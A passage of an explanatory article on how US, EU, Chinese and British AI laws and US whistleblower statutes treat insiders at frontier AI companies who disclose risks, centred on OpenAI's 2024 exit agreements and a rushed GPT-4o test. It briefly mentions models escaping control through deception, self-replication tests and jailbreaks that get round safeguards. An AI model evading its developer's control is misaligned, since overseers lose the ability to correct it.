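# AI regulation and whistleblower protections: how laws on frontier AI treat insiders who disclose risks

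## AI rules in 2024 and the risks they addressed

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers from punishing workers who disclose wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work. The United States has had such laws for nuclear power, aviation, trucking and finance for decades. States began to pass them for artificial intelligence in 2025, a year after California's governor vetoed a first attempt there. California and Illinois have now enacted protections for some employees of the companies that train the most powerful AI models, according to a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests such models. These laws exist because the people who train and test a model see its failures first, and their employer has much control over what anyone else learns.

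By 2024 governments had written many rules on AI, but most dealt with biased hiring software, faked videos and chatbots that pass for people. The few that dealt with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system were voluntary, not yet in force, or about to end.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, expensive to train, on which companies build many different products. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in 2024, uses the terms this way. Its examples from March 2025 include Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and o3 from OpenAI, both American companies, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

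That definition is awkward in a statute because "most capable" changes every few months, and a company needs to know before it starts a project whether a law will apply. Legislators have therefore mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers in the format computers use for fractions.

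Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate how many operations the training took. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two of these make a prediction, and four work out how each parameter should change. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15 trillion is about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported.

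The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its threshold at 10^26, and California, New York and Illinois later chose the same number for their own laws. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more operations than the EU threshold and a bit more than a third of the American one. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had reached 10^26.

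Compute has several advantages as a legal test. A developer must buy or rent chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. Finally, a compute test spares small firms because large training runs are expensive. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the price of a 10^25 training run at tens of millions of euros and counted only "a handful of companies" that develop models in this class.

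But compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, as the text of Biden's order in the Federal Register (2023) shows. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had tens of billions of parameters and posed a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by escaping human control through deception. It then told the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions for reporting, and supplied the 10^26 figure to use in the meantime. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the figure was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so the drafters evidently thought a given amount of compute was more worrying in some kinds of model than in others.

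The order also covered the machines, through a separate duty to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed such a cluster would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26. (Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is a more realistic guess.)

Compute thresholds can miss capable models as developers learn to train them with less compute. DeepSeek reported that the base model behind R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet the model is on Bommasani and colleagues' list of frontier examples. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommend that lawmakers be ready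 to replace the metric as well as the number. The AI Act has some of this flexibility. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The American state laws instead add a revenue test and apply most of their duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A whistleblower clause in a frontier AI law normally protects only the staff of companies that the law covers. If a company trains a dangerous model cheaply enough to fall outside the law, its engineers may lose that protection, and the public may lose its right to a safety report.

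### Discrimination in decisions about people

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, the most ambitious American AI statute of 2024, on 17 May. It concerned software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and did not target frontier models as such. The Act covered both the developers of "high-risk" systems and the deployers, the businesses that use them. From February 2026 both would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination.

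"Reasonable care" is vague, so the act gave companies a way to show they had taken it. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a court would presume that a deployer had used reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year, and let people correct their data and appeal to a human. A developer earned the same presumption by documenting its system for customers and by telling the attorney general about known or foreseeable risks of discrimination within 90 days of discovering that the system had probably caused discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

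Under that last duty, the company had an incentive to report on itself, and its own data scientists were the people most likely to know whether it had done so. The legislature's summary lists no protection for a data scientist who went to the attorney general before the company did.

The act never took effect in this form. Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and the legislature later postponed its start to June 2026. President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, singled out Colorado's act and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued in federal court, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement while the court considered an injunction.

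On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the new law removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the notices to the attorney general. The remaining provisions mostly give rights to the people affected by automated decisions. A business must tell people when it uses automated technology that materially influences a decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for corrections and human review.

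According to the legislature's summary, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), the replacement also divides liability under anti-discrimination law between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, and a developer is not liable for uses it never intended, advertised or contracted for. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

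In Europe, the AI Act covered the same kind of harm through its category of high-risk systems, which includes software for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products, according to a Council of the EU statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, as *Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the postponement came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

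Whether these laws applied to a frontier developer depended on how its model was used. A company that sold its model as a hiring tool would have had the same duties as any other vendor. But Colorado's act didn't cover a model just because it could explain how to culture a pathogen.

### Synthetic media, privacy and consumer deception

Faked images and voices led to more legislation than any other AI topic in 2024, probably because everyone could see the problem. By the end of that year, around twenty states had laws on deceptive AI content in elections. Tennessee's ELVIS Act let people sue anyone who cloned their voice without permission. In September 2024, California passed several laws on election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes and digital copies of performers. A federal judge blocked most of one of the election laws that October on free speech grounds. The sexual deepfake laws have been less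 open to legal challenge.

Most of these statutes regulate the person who makes or spreads a fake, but some regulate the providers of AI tools. California also passed a law in 2024 requiring large providers of generative AI to put digital watermarks in their output. The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Amendments in 2026 gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply and added a ban on tools that generate nude images of real people. Executive Order 14110 had only asked the Commerce Department for a report on techniques such as watermarking and provenance tracking.

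The rules on privacy and consumer deception were lighter and usually required disclosure. Utah required chatbots in various settings to identify themselves as artificial, and Colorado's act had a similar rule for systems that talk to consumers. California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024, required developers of generative AI, starting in January 2026, to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works. The executive order stated that existing consumer protection law applied to AI and that the government would enforce it.

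AB 2013 applies to the companies that train frontier models and requires them to disclose information about their training data. It does not require them to disclose what their models can do, so a developer could comply fully without revealing whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control

The remaining risks are the ones that later frontier AI laws address. California's SB 53, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as AI help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that evades its developer's control. Officials were well aware of these dangers in 2024, but surprisingly few legal duties resulted.

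In the United States, Executive Order 14110 mostly directed federal agencies to write guidelines, build testing tools and study biological risks. One section also required companies developing dual-use foundation models, or intending to, to report to the government on a continuing basis. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The reports had to cover training plans, physical and digital security, who held the model weights (the trained parameters that make up the model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

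The government was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, a developer had to report any tests it had run on whether its model could lower the barrier to biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The order set no minimum amount of testing and gave no official the power to stop a release. If a company left out an alarming result, the Commerce Department would have had trouble noticing unless someone inside the company told it, and the order gave that person no protection.

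In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer by the Congressional Research Service, finds some of the same tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, but the oversight of frontier models in that order is voluntary.

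The EU chose binding law. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts this with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that made up most of the world's AI governance. Besides its rules on high-risk systems, the AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and the act's recitals mention weapons, cyberattack and loss of control among them. Under *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

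So the law was there. It just didn't apply yet. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows that the chapter on general-purpose models applied only from 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce it against the providers of the most advanced models started a full year after that, on 2 August 2026. Unlike the high-risk duties, these dates survived the amendments of 2026. (The act also has a link to the EU's general directive on whistleblowers, which had its own starting date.)

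Elsewhere, the main instrument was voluntary commitments by companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. On paper this went further than the executive order, which never required a company to stop. But no regulator could enforce the commitments, and each company set its own threshold. Several signatories published their frameworks by the agreed deadline of February 2025, while others missed it and faced no legal consequence.

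Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit, and its AI Safety Institute, a government body with strong technical capacity, tested frontier models before release when developers agreed. No statute supported this work. The Conservative government's 2023 white paper left existing regulators to apply five general principles within their own fields. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models but introduced no bill that year.

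China's rules, by contrast, were binding and already in force. Its Interim Measures of August 2023 applied to generative AI services offered to the public. Providers had to use lawful training data and keep prohibited content out of their models' output, and services capable of influencing public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Separate rules required labels on synthetic media. These obligations mainly governed the content that public services gave users. The Interim Measures did not cover research that a company kept in-house. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a non-binding framework that discussed loss of control and misuse for weapons.

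At the end of 2024, companies training frontier models therefore had few legal duties aimed at large-scale harm. In the United States, their only such federal duty was a reporting requirement under an executive order that would remain in force for only three more weeks. Their duties in Europe would begin seven months later. Britain imposed none, and China's binding rules mostly addressed other issues. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, but the governor vetoed it in September.

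Developers were still subject to tort claims, export controls and criminal law, like any other business, and someone injured by a reckless release might well have won in court. But those laws mostly act after the damage, and they gave a worried employee very little to cite beforehand. If a company had promised in Seoul to test its model for biological risks, then skipped the tests to meet a launch date, an engineer who knew this would have known of a broken promise and perhaps a grave danger, but she would have had a hard time naming a law her employer had broken.

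### Six questions about any whistleblower law

Whistleblower protections vary widely, and whether a law would help that engineer depends on its details. An example from trucking makes these details easier to see. A driver for an American haulage company finds that his truck's brakes are failing. He tells his manager, who orders him to drive anyway. He calls the safety regulator, and a week later the company fires him. The Surface Transportation Assistance Act, a federal law of 1982, covers this situation, and one can analyze it by asking six questions.

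1. Whom does the law protect? The trucking law covers drivers, mechanics, freight handlers and others whose work directly affects vehicle safety, and even a self-employed driver while he is at the wheel. A payroll clerk who overheard a conversation about the brakes would probably be out of luck. The people inside the boundary are usually called covered employees, and in AI the hard cases are contractors, former staff and outside evaluators.
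2. For disclosing what? The driver's complaint has to relate to a breach of a vehicle safety rule. Bad brakes qualify easily. Some whistleblower laws also protect warnings about a danger that breaks no rule.
3. On what degree of belief? If an inspector later finds that the brakes were sound, the driver keeps his protection as long as his belief was reasonable. A harsher law could make him prove that he was right. A more lenient one could ask only whether he was sincere.
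4. Disclosing to whom? Telling the manager counts, and so does telling the regulator. The trucking law doesn't name newspapers, so a driver who sent his photographs to a reporter would be taking a much larger risk.
5. With what remedy, and who has to prove what? The driver has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the company to give him back his job, his lost pay and compensation, plus up to $250,000 in punitive damages. The company will say that it fired him for lateness. He has to show only that his complaint was a contributing factor in the decision. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway. This rule, the burden of proof, often decides the case, because employers rarely write down that they are retaliating.
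6. Can a contract waive the right? Under the trucking law it can't. If the driver had signed away his protection when he took the job, the signature would have no effect.

A whistleblower law that is weak in one respect can fail to protect workers even if it is strong in others. A generous remedy doesn't help a worker the law doesn't cover, and a covered worker who reports to the wrong recipient may have no case, however serious the danger they reported.

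Trucking is also the easy case because regulators have specified how brakes must perform, so a driver can compare his truck with the rule. No comparable rule existed for frontier models in 2024. A statute that protected only reports of illegal conduct would therefore have left out much of what an AI researcher might most want to report. To cover reports of danger, a statute would have had to specify how much danger was enough and how sure of it the researcher had to be.

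## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the gap in existing law

Congress became interested in what AI workers can safely report after a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been telling departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew most of these terms within a week, but by then some of its current and former staff wanted changes that went well beyond the exit agreements.

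### The exit papers

OpenAI's employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, a share in the ownership of the company. Equity "vests" in stages while a person works, and people in the industry generally regard vested equity as pay they have already earned. Employees of a listed company such as Google can sell it on the stock market. OpenAI, valued at about $80 billion, was private, so its employees had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organizes. OpenAI could therefore hurt a former employee by cancelling her equity or by excluding her from tender offers.

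OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release, which waives legal claims against the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The release came with a non-disclosure agreement, which protects secrets such as how a company trains its models, and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism, even if it is based on public facts. According to Vox's first report, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024), the ban on criticism lasted for life, and a former employee who even acknowledged that the agreement existed was violating it.

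In two cases that Vox examined, the exit papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI pushed back when the employees asked for another week or two. California requires employers to allow at least five business days for consulting a lawyer about a separation agreement, so the deadline may have been lawful. After one former employee took legal advice and declined to sign, OpenAI warned him in new papers that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

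Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, also refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated this was about 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticize the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied, so he had no right to publish internal evidence to support his criticism.

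It is less clear whether Kokotajlo lost his equity. OpenAI told Vox that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which Futurism found hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account of giving his up. Both accounts can be true, because he refused to sign papers that made signing a condition of keeping the equity, but the company may not have carried out the threat.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized on 18 May and wrote that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox had obtained a separation letter signed by Kwon, and incorporation documents that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the company that held employees' equity. Those documents let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could take part in tender offers.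 Altman may not have read every clause he signed. But the threat to employees' equity appeared in several documents, and OpenAI's representatives repeated it in emails to people who asked for more time, so it wasn't just an old clause left in a template.

On 22 and 23 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and would not cancel vested equity, whether or not a person had signed. It also released former employees from existing non-disparagement clauses unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes this as freeing a majority of past employees. Confidentiality agreements stayed in force. OpenAI said of tender offers only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it didn't expect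 this to change.

Anthropic also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements after the publicity about OpenAI's terms, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven, including Kokotajlo, signed by name. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

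The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. They said that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed employees to raise concerns only with the companies that might be causing the problem. The signatories added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they "focus on illegal activity", and no regulation yet covered many of the risks that concerned them.

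They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
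4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, because it asks that employees be free to go to the public when no adequate anonymous process for raising concerns exists. The signatories accepted that staff should try such a process first where there is one, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

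*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability might also help someone else reproduce it. The signatories' conditions address some of these concerns, but they didn't specify who would decide whether a process had failed. An employee dissatisfied with the board's answer may think the process has failed, while the board would presumably disagree.

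The letter also gave few specifics and described no incident at any company, an omission Platformer raised in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Confidentiality agreements would explain the silence, but so would having no particular incident to report. An outsider couldn't tell which explanation was correct.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. An internal hotline meets only part of the second principle, because the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company.

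### The complaint to the SEC

The next step was a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what companies tell investors. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, about a complaint they had recently filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government reward for doing so. The law firm KKC publicized the complaint on 13 July in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

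No agency regulated AI safety, so the matter went to the SEC, which at least had a rule against contracts that silence people.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The company also pointed out that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms, but the complaint also concerned employment and non-disclosure agreements.

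Members of Congress from both parties then questioned OpenAI. Five senators, led by the Democrat Brian Schatz, asked how it would keep its public safety commitments. Kwon replied on 31 July that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The next day Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), a Republican from Iowa, asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. His office had already requested documents twice in July and received none, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both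 Democrats, wrote to ask whether federal intervention was necessary, according to the law firm Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024). Grassley introduced a federal whistleblower bill for AI workers the following year.

OpenAI meanwhile improved its own rules. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern turns out to be unfounded. The January 2026 version explicitly covers concerns about the safety or societal impact of the company's technology. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy of any frontier AI company. On paper, it is more generous than most whistleblower statutes because it protects people who raise concerns about technology that is lawful but dangerous. But OpenAI wrote the policy,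 can change it, and investigates complaints that arise under it.

### A rushed safety test

Grassley linked the agreements to the testing of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to test new models rigorously, and it had since adopted a Preparedness Framework, its procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. GPT-4o was the first major opportunity to apply the framework. The Washington Post reported in July, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet the launch date. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began, and the testers had to fit the evaluations into a single week.

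A representative of the preparedness team admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team didn't want to repeat the experience, but maintained that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had held dry runs and arranged for evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

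OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reported that more than 100 outside testers had worked on the model from early March to late June. Part of that period fell after the launch, but the later testers may have been examining some multimedia features that OpenAI had held back. Even the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. They complained that the company hadn't checked the model carefully enough, and none told the Post that it was dangerous.

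In a hypothetical case, one of the testers, an employee in San Francisco, thinks a week is too short to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. She tells her manager, who keeps to the launch date. She then sends a federal agency a description of the problem and a copy of the test schedule, and OpenAI fires her. Of the six questions that decide a whistleblower case, the hardest for her is the one about what she disclosed, though under some statutes her claim would fail on an earlier question.

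### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron exposed an accounting fraud that few insiders had reported. The act protects workers at public companies who report certain kinds of fraud, or breaches of SEC rules, to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The deadline and the burden of proof are the same as for truck drivers, and in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the Supreme Court confirmed that a worker doesn't have to prove a retaliatory motive. An employer can't use a contract to take these rights away.

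The Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably would not protect our tester, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act also protects employees of private contractors that work for public companies. Her lawyer could argue that this covers OpenAI, which supplied models to Microsoft, but lower courts have tended to read the decision narrowly, so the argument would be unlikely to succeed. A tester at Google or Meta would be better placed, since their shares trade publicly. She would still have to report what she reasonably believed was fraud or a breach of an SEC rule, and a hurried test alone would not qualify as either.

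The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 does cover private companies, and a worker who wins a retaliation case under it can recover double her lost pay. However, it protects only people who report possible violations of securities law to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an employee who had complained only inside his company had no claim under the act. If OpenAI had fired the tester after she spoke to her manager but before she wrote to the SEC, she would have had no claim either. Nor would she have gained one by writing to the Commerce Department, which at the time collected reports on AI models.

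If the tester did write to the SEC first, she would still need a securities violation to report, most likely fraud. Private companies sell securities too, and OpenAI was raising money from investors. If it told them that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, knowing this was false, and the claim mattered to their decision to invest, that could be securities fraud. The tester would need only a reasonable belief that this had happened, but she worked on biological risks and had probably never seen what OpenAI told its investors. A court might also dismiss a statement as vague as "we test our models extensively" as ordinary salesmanship.

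The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act on the wording of a contract alone, even if the company has not punished anyone, and it has applied the rule to private firms. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards.

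The complaint against OpenAI relied on Rule 21F-17, and that argument looks fairly strong. If the agreements required employees to get OpenAI's consent before approaching federal authorities, with no exception for the SEC, they were probably unlawful. But the rule protects only communication about securities violations, so it wouldn't make a report about biological risks a protected disclosure. It also doesn't give a dismissed employee her job back.

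### California Labor Code section 1102.5

LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing whistleblower law for frontier AI workers, since most of their employers have headquarters in the state. It bars employers, including private companies, from retaliating against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any federal or state statute, or any federal, state or local rule or regulation. She can report it to a government agency or to someone at work with authority over her or the power to investigate.

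Our tester has a strong case on most points here. She was an employee in California, and both of her reports went to recipients covered by the statute. OpenAI might argue that she had disclosed nothing to her manager, who already knew how long the tests had taken. The California Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), where a bar worker had complained about unpaid wages to an owner who evidently knew about them. The burden of proof, which is the same as in the trucking law, also favours her. Since 2024, if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of the report, a court must presume retaliation unless the employer rebuts it.

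She would struggle to name a law that OpenAI broke. Executive Order 14110 set no minimum amount of testing. OpenAI's promise to the White House was voluntary, and the Preparedness Framework was company policy. The Seoul commitments, also voluntary, came eight days after the launch. If she reported only that the model might be dangerous and that nobody had checked properly, section 1102.5 probably wouldn't protect her.

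The tester's case is better framed as a report of consumer deception. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids companies to deceive consumers, and regulators have used it against companies that broke their published privacy promises. California has a similar law. If OpenAI told customers that it had tested GPT-4o rigorously, and the tester reasonably believed that this was untrue, she was reporting a violation of a statute. She wouldn't have had to cite the statute in her report, though her lawyer would later have to identify one.

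This is the best argument against the claim that existing law left AI workers unprotected. Frontier developers make frequent public statements about safety, so an insider who discovers a serious lapse will often have discovered a misleading statement as well. If OpenAI had skipped a test and announced a pass, the argument would have worked well for an employee who knew. It is weaker on the facts the Post reported, because OpenAI ran the tests and considered a week sufficient. The tester disagreed with that professional judgement, and a court might well conclude that she had no reasonable grounds to call it a deception.

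### Workplace safety and wrongful dismissal

The Occupational Safety and Health Act adds little protection for the tester. It protects workers who complain about unsafe conditions at their workplace, but she feared that a stranger would use the model to make a weapon, which is a danger to the public and unrelated to conditions in OpenAI's offices. The act also gives a dismissed worker only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department and doesn't let her sue the employer herself.

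She could also sue for wrongful dismissal. Courts in most states allow such claims when an employer fires someone for a reason that violates clear public policy. LawAI notes that whistleblowing often qualifies when it improves public safety, but that employees find it hard to predict whether a court will agree. This uncertainty matters because employees have to decide whether to speak before a court rules.

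In California the public policy must come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), a quality inspector lost his job after complaining that his company was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal aircraft safety regulations supplied the policy. The tester's situation was much like his, but frontier AI had no such regulations. She could fall back on the law against deceiving consumers, with the same weakness as before. This kind of claim also requires a dismissal, so it would have been of little use to someone like Kokotajlo, who resigned and then faced a threat to his equity.

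### Danger without illegality

Together, these laws protect more AI disclosures than the Right to Warn letter suggested. They cover reports of lies to investors, lies to customers, and attempts to keep employees from talking to the SEC. But almost all of them depend on a violation of law, and a company can create a serious danger without breaking the law.

In an example from LawAI, a company's own tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with making biological weapons after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), but the company releases it anyway. An employee could report a deception if the company had told the public that the model was safe. But if it had said nothing, or had published the results honestly, she would be reporting a danger and no obvious offence. Her protection would depend on what the company had said about the model, however dangerous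 it was. A company that promised little would be less exposed to whistleblowing than one that made detailed safety commitments and broke them.

Disclosing confidential documents raises the same problem. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the tester's schedule counted as a trade secret and she suspected no violation, this immunity would not cover her. OpenAI could also invoke her non-disclosure agreement. A court might refuse to enforce it against her, but she could not be sure of that without risking a lawsuit.

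Some whistleblower laws outside AI already addressed part of this problem. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. New York has applied a similar standard to private employers since 2022, and Illinois since 2025. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read those words as requiring a catastrophe. If a tester in New York had found and reported in 2024 that GPT-4o gave useful instructions for growing a pathogen, they would have had a good case for protection, even if OpenAI had broken no law.

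But the tester in this example believed only that a week was too short to know whether the model was dangerous. A company could argue that an inadequate test is a gap in its knowledge and not a "specific" danger, and a court might agree. To protect her reliably, a law would have to cover reports of inadequate testing, and it would first have to say how developers must test.

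## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 would have regulated how frontier developers approach testing and protected staff who reported that a company had fallen short. It was the first American bill to combine the two. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. That August, it passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which uses the bill's full name. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

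### Covered models and critical harm

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar thresholds, except for inflation adjustments. The bill had no revenue test, so a start-up that raised enough money for one training run above the thresholds would have had the same duties as Google.

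The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis from June, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the compute needed for the bill to cover them. The staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause the kind of disaster the bill was meant to prevent.

The bill's term for such a disaster was "critical harm", and it covered four kinds:

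- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
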